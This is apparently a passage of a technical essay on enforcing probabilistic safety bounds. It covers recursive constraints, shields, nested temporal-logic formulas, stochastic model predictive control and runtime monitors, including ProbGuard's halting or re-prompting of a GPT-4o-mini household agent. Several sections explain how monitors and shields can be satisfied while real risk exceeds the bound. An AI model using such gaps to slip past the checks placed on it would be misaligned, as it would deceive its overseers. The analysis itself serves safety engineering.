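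After the reading "rocky", the rover has incurred no cost, so W is 0. Tunnel A would make V equal to 8, which is more than 5, so the policy has to choose something else. The low expected cost after a "clear" reading no longer helps, because that reading occurs in a different history.

A recursive constraint subtracts the expected cost already incurred from the agent's limit, while a fresh bound at each state restores the full limit. If a rover with a limit of 5 has already incurred an expected cost of 3, it has 2 left under the recursive constraint (ignoring the discount) and 5 under a fresh bound. The machine that breaks down with probability 0.0001 at each step can be left running forever under the every-state bound with T = 10 and p = 0.001. A recursive constraint with a limit of 0.001 counts 0.0001 against that limit for each step, including the steps the machine has survived, so the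 operator must switch it off after ten steps.

To use the constraint for harm in this way, a modeller has to assign the cost when the agent takes the risk, and set it to the probability of harm on the next step. If the modeller instead assigns a cost of 1 when harm occurs, any history in which the agent observes harm has a cost of at least 1. The constraint then forbids all harm that the agent can observe, just as the every-state formula does without its guard.

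Random choices don't help under the recursive constraint. Once the agent has acted, the action is part of the history, so each action the policy might pick must satisfy the limit by itself. The robot that takes the shortcut once in 500 runs therefore violates the constraint, even if the harm would follow immediately. Ho and colleagues prove that whenever some policy meets the constraint, at least one optimal policy makes no random choices. They also prove that Bellman's principle holds if the remaining allowance is part of the state. Haviv's example still has no solution, because the history that leads into the group of states with 20% bad time exceeds the limit whatever the agent does.

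### How much reward the recursive constraint costs

Ho and colleagues' planning algorithm, ARCS, first computes a policy with the lowest expected cost it can find. It then builds a tree of possible histories and discards any history from which even the lowest possible cost exceeds what is left of the limit. If ARCS finishes, its policy meets the constraint and is close to optimal, but on some problems it may never finish.

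They compared it with several planners that limit the expected cost only at the start. One of these, CGCP, also has a version that replans at every step, using the updated belief and the remaining allowance. The test problems were the simplified cave, a larger cave with three tunnels, a game in which the agent can listen, at a cost, for a tiger behind one of two doors, and a rover that collects rock samples on maps of different sizes. A run violates the limit if its cost exceeds the limit at any point. Each cell gives the share of simulated runs that violated the limit, followed by the average reward.

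| Problem (limit) | CGCP | CGCP with replanning | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave (5) | 51%, 12.00 | 0%, 6.12 | 0%, 10.00 |
| Tiger (3) | 75%, −1.69 | 14%, −2.98 | 0%, −5.75 |
| Rock samples, small (1) | 51%, 10.43 | 78%, 1.68 | 0%, 6.52 |
| Rock samples, medium (1) | 41%, 11.98 | 18%, 9.64 | 0%, 11.77 |
| Rock samples, large (1) | 36%, 10.78 | 20%, 11.17 | 0%, 6.61 |
| Three tunnels (1) | 50%, 1.61 | 31%, 1.22 | 0%, 1.03 |

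The zeros for ARCS are expected, since it accepts only policies that meet the constraint. CGCP's average cost was within the limit on all six problems, or above it by no more than simulation error would explain, yet between 36% and 75% of its runs were in violation. An operator could not have detected these violations from the average alone.

Replanning with the remaining allowance usually reduced the violations but eliminated them only in the simplified cave. This is probably because each new plan still limits only an average, so when it chooses at random between two actions, the next action can be the one that uses more of the allowance.

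The loss under the recursive constraint varied widely between maps. On the medium rock-sampling map, ARCS earned 11.77 and CGCP earned 11.98, but on the large map ARCS earned only 6.61 and CGCP earned 10.78. Some of that gap probably comes from the algorithm rather than the constraint. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000, so that it no longer ruled anything out, ARCS still earned only 15.3 on the medium map after 1,000 seconds, while an ordinary planner without constraints earned 24.0. ARCS searches more slowly because it has to treat the same belief as a new case whenever the remaining allowance differs.

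## How can a controller be made to meet each bound, and what if no action can?

A planner such as ARCS works out a complete policy before the agent acts. A shield leaves the policy to the agent and only limits which actions it may take at each step, so it can also protect an agent that is still learning by trial and error. Some shields enforce the initial-state bound exactly. Others test each action separately in the agent's current state, but enforcing the every-state bound this way requires a much tighter threshold than one might expect.

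### A safety level for each state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach to each state a number between 0 and 1, called the safety level, which is an upper limit on the probability of harm from that point on. The level starts at p. At each step the agent chooses an action and a level for every possible next state. The average of these levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current level, and each level must be at least the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from that state.

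The first condition is much the same as Chow and Pavone's and leaves the same loophole. With a starting level of 0.001, the household agent can choose a level of 1 for r and 0 for the safe state n, since 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001. The second condition doesn't prevent this, because the lowest achievable risk is only 0.0005 at r (with the spare key) and 0 at n. So once locked out, the agent may wait for the locksmith. If it could also leave for the weekend with the burner on, making a fire certain, the shield would allow that too. Measured from the start, the probability of a fire would be 0.001, which the initial-state bound permits.

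The guarantee follows from the two conditions. At a harm state the lowest achievable risk is 1, so the level there must be 1. The average level over all runs starts at p and never rises. Runs that reach harm contribute their full probability to this average, and the other runs contribute at least 0, so the probability of harm can't exceed p. The bound holds however the agent picks among the permitted options, so it applies to a partly trained agent as well as a fully trained one, provided the designer knows the transition probabilities that affect safety.

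The bound in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' theorem has no time limit. To bound the probability of harm within T steps, a designer can add a step counter to the state and ignore harm after step T.

Their shield also never leaves the agent without a permitted action, as long as the lowest achievable risk at the start is at most p. This guarantee depends on how the designer computes the lowest risks. Ordinary value iteration works backwards from zero, as the recursion for T-step risk does, and approaches the true values from below. If it stopped early with an estimate of 0.0004 at r, the agent could choose that level and then have no action that kept to it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use estimates slightly above the true values. They also require each state to have an action for which the average estimate over the next states is no higher than the state's own estimate, so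 at least one action is always permitted.

When the lowest risks are exact, the best policy under this shield is the best of all policies that meet the initial-state bound. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for models with uncertain transition probabilities. Under mild assumptions, their shield admits every policy that meets the bound in the worst case. This helps an engineer because the shield reduces reward no more than the bound itself does. However, such a shield must also permit waiting at r, because blocking it would exclude a policy that meets the specification.

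### An allowance for each step

The shield in *RECREG* has simpler bookkeeping. It gives each step t an allowance ε_t, with the allowances adding up to at most the total limit ε, and it uses a backup policy trained to be as safe as possible. When the agent proposes an action, the shield computes the probability of harm if the agent takes that action and the backup policy takes over afterwards. If this probability is below ε_t, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

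These allowances depend on the step, not on the branch the run has taken. If a designer splits 0.001 equally over ten steps, each step has an allowance of 0.0001. At r, waiting for the locksmith has a risk of 0.5, so the shield blocks it. The key has a risk of 0.0005, which is also over the allowance, but the backup policy picks it because nothing safer is available. Although the shield is designed to meet only the initial-state bound, it doesn't let the agent save up its risk for a rare state. The agent therefore loses the extra reward for waiting, which the initial-state bound would have allowed.

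*RECREG*'s theorem requires the backup policy's own risk from the start to be below ε and the allowances to sum to at most ε. Taken literally, these conditions are not quite enough. Suppose ε is 0.001 and there are two steps, each with an allowance of 0.0005. The first step carries an unavoidable 0.0009 chance of harm. On the second, the agent can choose between a harmless action and one with a 0.0004 chance of harm. The backup policy takes the first step, since every action there exceeds the allowance. The risky action on the second step is within the allowance, so the shield allows it. The total risk is then about 0.0013, which exceeds ε because the allowances cover only the risk that the agent's choices add. A careful designer would require the backup policy's starting risk *plus* the allowances to be at most ε.

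Equal allowances are typically overcautious, as *RECREG* acknowledges. It describes an alternative in which the agent starts with all of ε and, after each step, subtracts only the probability that harm occurred on that step. Subtracting an action's entire future risk would count the same danger again at later steps. But this method can undercount risk. If an action has a 0.1% chance of leading to a state with a 90% risk of later harm, the agent subtracts nothing at first, and if it happens not to reach the dangerous state, it can take the same risk again.

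*RECREG* compares the two approaches on four small tasks, with the transition probabilities known in both cases. The table gives the measured probability of staying safe, followed by the average reward.

| Task (required safety) | Allowance for each step | Safety level for each state |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming (0.96) | 0.951, −21.4 | 0.990, −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing (0.95) | 1.000, 1.00 | 0.978, 0.93 |
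| Colour bomb grid (0.99) | 0.997, 26.3 | 0.985, 19.0 |
| Small Pac-Man (0.99) | 0.997, 0.995 | 0.993, 0.966 |

Two of the safety figures, 0.951 and 0.985, are below the requirement, but the shortfalls are within the reported margins of error. Agents using allowances earned more reward on every task than agents using safety levels, even though the safety levels admit the best policy that meets the bound. *RECREG* attributes the difference to learning, because an agent that has to choose a level for every possible next state has many more options to explore and may not find the best one in the time available.

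### Testing each action by itself

In 2020 Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues proposed a probabilistic shield that doesn't track the risk an agent has already taken. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adapts the idea to agents that learn from a fixed set of records. The shield allows an action if the probability of harm after it is below a threshold θ, *assuming the agent acts as safely as possible from then on*. Galesloot and colleagues say that ignoring past risk is a way to keep the computation manageable.

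With θ = 0.001, this shield blocks waiting at r and allows the key. Because it applies the same test at every state, it can be mistaken for an every-state bound with p = θ.

The proviso matters because a controller can pass the test at every step and still exceed the ceiling. Suppose a delivery robot has to pass ten junctions. At each one it can drive straight across, with a 0.0009 chance of a collision, or take a slow underpass with no risk. Driving across the first junction passes the test with a ceiling of 0.001, because a robot that then used the underpass nine times would have a total risk of 0.0009. Driving across passes at every other junction for the same reason. But a robot that drives across every time has a total risk of 1 − 0.9991^10, or about 0.9%, which is nine times the ceiling, because it never switches to the underpass as the test assumes it will.

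This is worse than risk building up slowly over many windows, because all ten crossings fall within one window of ten steps. The robot violates the initial-state bound as well as the every-state bound, even though each of its actions was admissible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues make the same criticism of the 2020 shield, which they say may violate safety in practice.

Dividing the threshold by the number of steps restores the guarantee. If every admissible action has a risk of at most p/T, then so does every step, and by the union bound the T-step risk is at most p from every state the agent can reach. A per-action shield with θ = p/T therefore enforces the every-state bound, as long as every reachable state has an admissible action. The robot would need θ = 0.0001 and would have to use every underpass, which is stricter than necessary because it could drive across one junction in ten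 and stay within the bound.

A per-action test can also exclude the policy with the highest reward. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a small example with a limit of 0.5 on expected cost. The best policy picks one of two actions with equal probability and has an expected cost of exactly 0.5, but a conventional shield would block the action with the higher expected cost altogether. Blocking it loses reward for someone who wants only a bound on the average, but suits someone who objects to a controller choosing at random whether to take a large risk.

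Galesloot and colleagues tested their shield on four problems, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. The largest is a game like Pac-Man in which an agent has to cross a seven-by-seven maze with two randomly moving ghosts. It has about 118,000 states, and θ was 0.01. For each repetition, they collected new records and trained one policy with the shield and another without it. For every amount of data they tried, the worst ten of the thousand policies trained with the shield had a better average score than all thousand trained without it.

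That's strong evidence that the shield helps when data are scarce. But the score is average reward with a penalty for reaching an unsafe state, so a higher score doesn't establish that a policy's risk is below 0.01, and the junctions example shows why we shouldn't assume it is.

### One policy for a nested formula

A more direct approach is to have an algorithm search for a policy that satisfies the nested formula. Standard model checking treats each P separately, but Ohlmann and colleagues require a single policy to satisfy the entire formula.

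The safest policy, meaning the one least likely to cause harm, can fail to meet a bound that another policy meets. Ohlmann and colleagues construct an MDP and a formula that requires at least 7/12 of runs to stay forever in states from which the chance of avoiding harm is at least 7/12. The safest policy avoids harm on 3/4 of runs, but only 1/2 of its runs stay in such states. Another policy keeps 2/3 of its runs in such states, so it satisfies the formula.

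The every-state bound can produce the same conflict, because it allows a small chance of immediate harm but rules out reaching any state where the chance of later harm exceeds p. If one route carries a 0.0009 chance of immediate harm and another carries a 0.0005 chance of a skid that always ends in harm, a controller with p = 0.001 has to take the first route, although it is nearly twice as likely to cause harm.

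Ohlmann and colleagues' own test had a similar result. A robot has to reach a goal at the top of a slippery seven-by-seven grid without touching the unsafe edges, and a central wall divides the grid into two corridors. The algorithm maximised the probability that the robot always stays in states from which it has a chance of 0.6 or more of avoiding the edges, at least until it reaches the goal. The best policy uses the right-hand corridor, where the average risk of touching an edge is higher than in the left-hand one but the robot is less likely to enter a state where the risk is high.

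### From local conditions to the whole formula

The method extends the idea of a safety level. The state carries a number for each P operator in the formula, meant as a lower limit on that operator's probability. It also carries a yes-or-no mark for each part of the formula that is true or false of a state. The policy chooses both an action and the numbers and marks for each possible next state.

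The conditions on these choices involve only a state and its immediate successors. A state may have a "yes" for P≥q[…] only if the corresponding number is at least q. The number for "always a" may be above 0 only if the state has a "yes" for a, and it may not exceed the average of the same number over the next states. Ohlmann and colleagues prove that if these conditions hold at every state the policy reaches, all the numbers are valid lower limits and everything with a "yes" is true, so the policy satisfies the formula.

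This formula requires the locked-out agent to stay, with probability at least 0.9999, in states from which harm has a probability of at most 0.001:

P≥0.9999[G P≥0.999[G ¬harm]]

It is the intermediate formula with p = 0.001 and δ = 0.0001, but without the guard and the deadline. Since there is no guard, the 0.0001 has to cover harm itself as well as dangerous states. The highest numbers that satisfy the conditions are:

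| Choice at r | Survival from r | Inner formula true at r? | Outer number at r | Outer number at s0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key | 0.9995 | yes | 0.9995 | 0.9999995 |
| Wait | 0.5 | no | 0 | 0.999 |

If the agent fetches the key, the outer number at s0 is above 0.9999 and the formula holds. If it waits, r fails the inner test, so every run through r counts as a failure. This lowers the outer number to 0.999, and the formula fails. The safety-level shield allowed the agent to wait because it tracked only the total probability of harm. The second number measures how often the agent gets into a dangerous state.

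To find a policy, the algorithm keeps a set of achievable combinations of numbers for each state, since one policy may do better on the inner number and another on the outer. It starts with policies certain to avoid harm, then works backwards as value iteration does. For each combination it finds, there is a policy that achieves it, though that policy may need memory to keep track of the numbers.

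The algorithm is also sure to find a solution after finitely many rounds, assuming some policy satisfies the formula even with every threshold slightly higher. No probability can be higher than 1, so a formula with P≥1 on the outside never meets this assumption. The every-state bound has this form, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Another difficulty with P≥1 is that Ohlmann and colleagues' fragment can't express the guard. Without the guard, an outer threshold of 1 forbids harm altogether, so a designer who uses the algorithm has to set the outer threshold below 1 and accept a small chance of entering a dangerous state.

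### How hard the search can be

Step-bounded formulas are also outside the fragment, because its grammar has no operator with a deadline. For the T-step risk, one could assign each state T numbers, one for each window length from 1 to T, and require the last to be at most p. The conditions would again be local, but the complexity results that Ohlmann and colleagues collect for such problems suggest that a general algorithm is unlikely.

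| Formulas | Policies | Finding a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Several limits on the probability of reaching bad states, without nesting | With memory and random choices | Polynomial time |
| PCTL without deadlines | Without memory or random choices | NP-complete |
| PCTL without deadlines, or only its safety fragment | With memory and random choices | Unknown |
| PCTL with operators that cover a finite window | With memory and random choices | Undecidable |

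Undecidable means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. (Ohlmann and colleagues also call the problem undecidable for PCTL in general in their introduction, but they list it as unknown in their detailed survey.) The result in the last row shows that no method can exist for the whole logic, which has many kinds of formula. It doesn't show that the every-state bound by itself is undecidable.

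Restricting the search to policies without memory or random choices makes it finite. A program can then check each policy by running the ordinary recursion on the Markov chain that the policy produces. But an eight-by-eight grid with four actions per cell has 4^64 such policies, about 3 × 10^38, which is too many to check one by one. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases, though a clever search may be fast on a particular model. If the search finds nothing, a policy with memory might still meet the bound.

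To meet the every-state bound, a designer can use a cautious shield with threshold p/T or try searches that may fail. Both approaches require that a solution exists.

### When every action is too dangerous

A controller can run out of acceptable actions because it didn't look far enough ahead. Suppose a battery will catch fire on day 20, and the agent can remove it only up to day 5. With a window of ten days, the risk on day 5 is zero whatever the agent does, so a shield that checks only the current window doesn't require removal. On day 10 the fire enters the window and the risk is 1, but the agent can no longer remove the battery. A policy that removes the battery on day 1 would have met the every-state bound throughout. Control engineers call a method *recursively feasible* if an acceptable choice now always leaves an acceptable choice later, which this shield doesn't guarantee.

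Bad luck is harder to plan for because it can leave a system in a state where no action meets the bound. For example, a drone might have to stay within 1 metre of a line with a probability of at least 95% at each step. It can correct its position by up to half a metre per step, and gusts then move it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. At the start, the chance that it will be outside the limit at any given step is only about 0.1%. But occasionally a gust leaves it 1.2 metres from the line. Even the largest possible correction would then put it at 0.7 metres on average, with about an 84% chance of being within the limit at the next step, so no action can reach 95%.

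The problem is familiar in model predictive control, where a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first, measures the state and plans again. Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger discuss it in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (2018) for linear systems with disturbances that may be arbitrarily large. They require the state x(k) at each step k to lie in an allowed set with at least a given probability, *conditional on the initial state x(0)*. This is a form of the initial-state bound, but it limits the probability of being outside the set at each step separately, not the probability of ever being outside it.

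Hewing and colleagues contrast this choice with the constraints that many predictive controllers use, which condition on the currently measured state x(k), so only future disturbances are uncertain. Under their own constraint, past disturbances still count as random, as if nobody had observed them. For the drone at 1.2 metres, conditioning on the present gives 84%, while conditioning on the start still gives about 99.9%. Hewing and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy its constraints as seen from the start and violate them as seen from a later state. Requiring the constraints to hold as seen from later states can make the controller overly conservative and often leaves it with no feasible plan, especially when disturbances have no upper limit.

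### Keeping a plan that luck can't spoil

Their solution is to start each new planned trajectory from the state the previous plan predicted for the current time, rather than from the measured state. The constraints apply only to this planned trajectory, with a safety margin for the gap between the planned and actual states. If the old plan was feasible, its continuation still is, however large the last disturbance was.

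The measured state affects the controller's decisions in two other ways. It enters the cost that the controller minimises, so a drone that has strayed will usually try to return. And a fixed rule adds a correction proportional to the gap. Under this rule the gap evolves in the same way whatever the plan is, so its spread at every future step can be worked out before the start and used to set the margins. (A limit on the correction, such as the drone's half metre, becomes probabilistic too, because in general no hard limit can hold under unbounded disturbances.)

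The guarantee at the start is rigorous, but it does not cover the drone once it is 1.2 metres out. The constraints are still formally satisfied because they apply to the drone's planned position, near the middle of the corridor.

Hewing and colleagues describe two more common approaches. One plans for the worst possible disturbance, which usually requires disturbances of limited size. The other conditions on the measured state and switches to a recovery mechanism when the problem has no solution. Recovery mechanisms usually lose the strict guarantee, although one earlier controller regained it under the assumption that the distribution of disturbances has a single peak.

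The controller can also compromise between planning from the old plan and planning from the measurement, by letting the optimiser choose a starting point anywhere on the line between the two. If the plan put the drone at 0 and it is really at 0.8 metres, the new plan might start at 0.5. The controller always has a feasible choice because it can fall back on the old plan, and it can respond to the measurement when the constraints allow. However, the guarantee as seen from the start is harder to prove. The optimiser's choices alter the gap between the plan and the measurement, so the gap no longer evolves by a fixed rule, and the designer needs further assumptions or arguments.

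Another compromise is to condition on the current state only at chosen times, such as the start of each delivery. The bound then holds from the state the drone is in at those times, and gusts during a delivery can't make the constraints infeasible. But the drone may still be in great danger halfway through a delivery. A delivery may also start in a state where no action can meet the bound, so a fallback is still needed.

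The designer should fix these times in advance, because a controller that conditions afresh only when things have gone well can exceed its original limit. Suppose it gives state r a safety level of 1 and state n a level of 0, which uses up its total of 0.001. If it then reaches n and starts again with a new limit of 0.001 for the rest of the run, the total risk can be 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.002, which is twice the original limit.

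### Recovery clauses and exemptions

A specification can also say what the controller should do when it can't meet the bound. Galesloot and colleagues' theory assumes that every state has an action whose risk is below the threshold, which is false in any model where harm can become unavoidable before it happens. When a state has no such action, their shield allows the least risky action and any other whose risk is within a margin κ of that action's risk. In the Pac-Man experiment κ was 0.01, so an agent in a corner where the safest move has a 5% risk could also choose a move with a 6% risk.

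A clause like this makes sense when no action can meet the 1% bound, because demanding 1% there would leave the controller without instructions. But "take the least risky action" needs a definite meaning, and it can be inconsistent when risk is measured over a rolling window. Suppose that action a leads to certain harm in exactly ten steps, while b has a 50% chance of causing harm immediately and is safe otherwise. One step before this choice, a ten-step window doesn't yet include the harm from a, so a plan to take a has the lowest risk. When the choice arrives, the window includes that harm, and b has the lowest risk. No policy can be the least risky in both states. Without a deadline, the conflict disappears because one policy minimises the risk from every state.

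An exemption goes further by removing the bound from states that the controller can't influence. As with Chong and colleagues' proposal for Haviv's example, the limit on earlier decisions must still account for the danger in those states. If r has a 50% risk whatever the agent does, r can be exempt. But a careless design that raises the chance of reaching r from 0.001 to 0.01 should still fail at s0, where the risk rises from 0.0005 to 0.005.

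Counting the danger beforehand works only if the window is long enough to include the harm each decision can cause. In the battery example, the last state in which the agent could act is fifteen days before the fire. If the specification exempts every later state because no action there can meet the bound, a ten-day window that starts where the bound applies always ends before the fire, and the agent can leave the battery in place.

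Limiting how often the controller may use its recovery clause would also help. The intermediate formula does this by capping at δ the probability of ever entering a state with a risk above p. Combined with a recovery clause, the formula would allow a route on which a gust occasionally pushes the drone into such a state, but not one on which this happens regularly.

Even so, whether a state is beyond the controller's influence depends on which actions the designer has given it. A car without brakes can do nothing about a skid, so exempting uncontrollable states would excuse it in situations where a car with brakes has to pass the test. The household agent is helpless on the porch if it can only wait, but not if it can telephone a neighbour who has a key. Whoever grants the exemption therefore has to consider which actions the controller *could* have been given, and the model of the finished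 system doesn't include that information.

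## Which histories count when the state is hidden or the model is learned?

The every-state bound applies at "every reachable state", and in the examples so far the state has included everything that affects the risk. Real observers usually know less. The household agent on the porch can't see the burner, and a model learned from the agent's past behaviour may treat situations that differ greatly in danger as the same state.

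When the state is hidden or the model is learned, "every reachable state" can mean every true state, including facts nobody has observed. It can also mean every belief an observer could hold about the true state, or every state of a simplified model, each of which stands for many true states. A system can meet the bound on the probability of harm under one reading but not another.

### A fault that nobody can see yet

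Suppose one stove in ten thousand leaves the factory with a cracked gas valve that is certain to cause a fire within ten steps of first use. The other stoves are harmless, and a buyer can't tell which kind they have. For someone who has just unpacked a stove, the risk of fire is 0.0001, a tenth of the ceiling of p = 0.001.

The true state, however, includes the condition of the valve. "Valve cracked, no fire yet" is a reachable state with a ten-step risk of 1, so under the true-state reading the bound fails for every p below 1, no matter how rare cracks are.

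The same happens with any fixed fact that settles whether harm will occur. Suppose a robot makes all its random choices with a random number generator, draws the generator's starting value before the run, and faces no other randomness. If the model includes that value, everything after the start is determined, so the T-step risk is 0 or 1 in every state and the true-state reading forbids harm altogether. A model that treats each choice as random when the robot makes it may still satisfy the bound. This is an extreme case of the dependence on model detail described earlier.

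The belief reading avoids this problem because it limits only the risk that an observer could work out. Before a pressure test, the owner has no reason to treat this stove differently from any other. If a test reveals the crack, the owner's belief changes and the bound fails at that point.

### What an alarm does to the risk

In the four-state example, suppose an observer can't distinguish the rare state r from the safe state n except by an alarm. The alarm sounds with probability 0.99 in r and 0.01 in n. In a million runs, the average outcome after the first step is:

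| | Runs | Runs in r | Runs that end in harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 10,980 | 990 | 495 | 4.5% |
| Silence | 989,020 | 10 | 5 | 0.0005% |
| All runs | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

Before the observer knows whether the alarm has sounded, the risk is 0.0005. After an alarm, the belief in r is 990/10,980, or about 0.09, because false alarms from the far more common state n outnumber the true ones. Half the runs in r end in harm, so the risk is about 0.045, 45 times the limit of 0.001. The system therefore fails the bound under the belief reading.

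Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the risks after an alarm and after silence average to the original risk of 0.0005. The alarm contributes 0.01098 × 0.04508 = 0.000495, and silence contributes 0.000005.

The system also fails under the true-state reading, but on different runs. It fails there on the 1,000 runs that enter r, where the risk is 50%. Under the belief reading, it fails on the 10,980 runs with an alarm, although 9,990 of them are in n, where the risk is zero. The ten runs that are in r with a silent alarm pass under the belief reading, because an observer would reasonably put their risk at about one in 200,000.

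More evidence can resolve some of the doubt. The odds of r against n start at 1 to 999, and an alarm multiplies them by 0.99/0.01, or 99. If a second, independent alarm of the same kind also sounds, the odds rise to 9,801 to 999, so the belief in r is 91% and the risk is about 45%. If it is silent, the odds fall by a factor of 99, back to 1 to 999, and the risk returns to 0.05%.

### Worse sensors make the bound easier to meet

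If the designer removes the alarm, the observer's risk after the first step stays at 0.0005, and the system passes under the belief reading. A system with a weak alarm would also pass, but only if the alarm is no more than about twice as likely to sound in r as in n. Above that ratio, an alarm raises the belief in r above 0.2% and the risk above 0.001. A supplier who has to meet the bound could therefore benefit from fitting a bad alarm.

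A less informed observer's risk is an average of the risks that a better informed observer would calculate. If every true state meets the bound, so does every belief, assuming that observers notice harm when it occurs. If every belief of an observer with good sensors meets the bound, so does every belief of an observer with poor ones. The reverse is not true in either case. For an observer who sees only a clock and whether harm has occurred, the requirement is close to the weak case discussed earlier, in which the bound applies at every time instead of at every state.

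A specification based on beliefs must therefore define whose beliefs count. It could require particular sensors, or use the beliefs of an investigator with the system's complete logs instead of the controller's. The verdict then depends on the choice of observer rather than on the danger. But a controller can respond only to what it observes, so a limit on risks it can't distinguish gives it no guidance about what to do differently.

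The risk itself also depends on what the agent can observe. Norman, Parker and Zou (2015), in *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems*, describe a system that moves at random into one of two places. The controller should leave one at once and wait for one unit of time in the other. A controller that can tell the places apart always reaches its goal, but if they look the same, its chance of success is at most 0.5. Calculating the lowest achievable risk from the true states would give zero even when the places look the same, though no controller could achieve that without telling them apart.

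### Re-checking the bound during operation

Norman and colleagues turn a model with hidden states into a belief MDP, whose states are the possible beliefs. A checker could in principle test the bound at each belief, but there are infinitely many, and Norman and colleagues note that computing the best or worst probability of ever reaching a target is undecidable in general. According to the survey *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), a method proposed for these models approximates the beliefs by a finite grid and accepts only path formulas built from simple state labels. It therefore cannot check the every-state formula, which puts one P operator inside another.

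A monitor has an easier task because it needs only the belief that the observer holds now. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, assign a risk to each true state, such as the probability of a crash within H steps, which is the T-step risk with T = H. The risk after a sequence of observations is the average of these risks, weighted by the belief:

risk(b) = Σ b(s) × f_T(s)

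Here b(s) is the probability that the belief b assigns to state s. After each step, the monitor uses the model's transition probabilities to update the probability of each state, multiplies each result by the probability of the new observation in that state, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Then it recalculates the risk and compares it with the ceiling.

In their example, a plane is about to land while a vehicle moves near the runway, and an imperfect sensor reports the vehicle's position. Under one assumed pattern of behaviour, the first two reports leave two possible positions for the vehicle, with probabilities 4/13 and 9/13. After a third report, the probability that the vehicle is in the dangerous position as the plane arrives is only about 0.0001. Any single report could be wrong, so the monitor has to use the whole sequence.

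The calculation is much harder if the model contains choices that nobody has fixed, such as whether the vehicle's driver waits. Each way of making those choices can produce a different belief, and Junges and colleagues use the highest resulting risk. They construct models with 2n + 1 states in which the monitor has to track 2^n beliefs, which is more than a million for 41 states. Instead of tracking beliefs, they can copy the model once for each observation, send every run that contradicts the observations back to the start, and compute the highest probability of ending in danger. The running time of this method grows only polynomially, but its memory use still grows with the length of the sequence of observations.

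Junges and colleagues show that the error in the risk has no upper limit if a monitor takes the shortcut of dropping states with a very low probability from the belief. In the four-state example, a monitor that dropped r before the alarm, because its probability was only 0.001, would assign n a probability of 1. It would then treat the alarm as false and report a risk of 0 instead of 4.5%. Later evidence for r would not correct the error, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

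Re-checking only finds violations, whereas the recursively constrained planners described earlier rule them out in advance. But a designer can have the monitor trigger a response and include that response in the model. If the operator halts the run after every alarm and halting reliably prevents the fire, the risk after an alarm is 0 and the combined system passes under the belief reading. In a million runs, halting prevents 495 of the 500 harms but also stops 10,485 runs that would have ended safely.

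### ProbGuard, a monitor with a simplified model

The ProbGuard monitor re-checks the risk in a similar way on its learned Markov chain. Each state of the chain is one combination of answers to a few yes-or-no questions that an expert chooses, such as whether the stove is on. Wang and colleagues counted the transitions between these states in 30 recorded runs for each task.

ProbGuard intervenes when the probability of staying safe from the current state is below a threshold θ. In one example, the probability is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning gives the safety rule, the current state and the transition that makes the situation risky.

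A threshold of θ corresponds to a limit of p = 1 − θ on the risk over the whole future. Wang and colleagues calculate the probability for every state in advance, so before deployment an engineer could list the states where it is below θ. That would check the limit at every state of the simplified model.

Their household tests used an agent based on the language model GPT-4o-mini. The results were:

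| Response to a low probability of safety | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The last two rows are the versions described earlier, which reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60% and 65.37%. Halting at θ = 0.9 kept less than a fifth of the completed tasks, while re-prompting kept 80.4%. The strictest halting rule avoided unsafe behaviour on 38% of runs but lost a completed task on 49%. This is probably partly because the agent's average risk without a monitor was about 41%, so many tasks must have started with a risk above the 10% that θ = 0.9 allows. Halting the agent at the first step of such a task reduces the danger only by giving up the task.

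Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on the Apollo driving system in simulation. ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. At θ = 0.3, which raised no false alarms on a separate set of safe runs, the longest warning was 15.84 seconds, but three of the seven were shorter than one second. Raising θ to 0.7 extended the longest warning to 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard then also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so the extra warning time is hardly evidence of better prediction.

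### Histories that share a state

ProbGuard treats all histories that lead to the same combination of answers as equivalent. In the kitchen example, the answers record whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether its ten minutes are up. An agent that left one minute ago is therefore in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago. The danger rises with every minute, but the estimate stays the same until the rule has been broken. To track the danger, the model would need separate states for different lengths of absence. Wang and colleagues do add a countdown to track elapsed time for traffic laws with a time limit.

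The risk in a merged state is an average over the situations that led to it in the recorded runs. Suppose a modeller merges r and n into a state m, and records a million runs for ten steps after the system enters m. About 500 of roughly ten million transitions out of m lead to harm, so the learned probability of harm from m is 0.00005 per step and 0.0005 over ten steps. An every-state check with p = 0.001 then passes, because the model no longer has a state with a 50% risk.

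Without a deadline, the same model gives the opposite result. Each step from m has a 0.00005 chance of harm and otherwise returns to m, so harm is eventually certain in the model. In the real system, harm from r can only come on the next step. ProbGuard would intervene at m for any θ above 0. Adding a "task finished" state prevents this in tasks that end, and Wang and colleagues also mention a finite-horizon version of the query.

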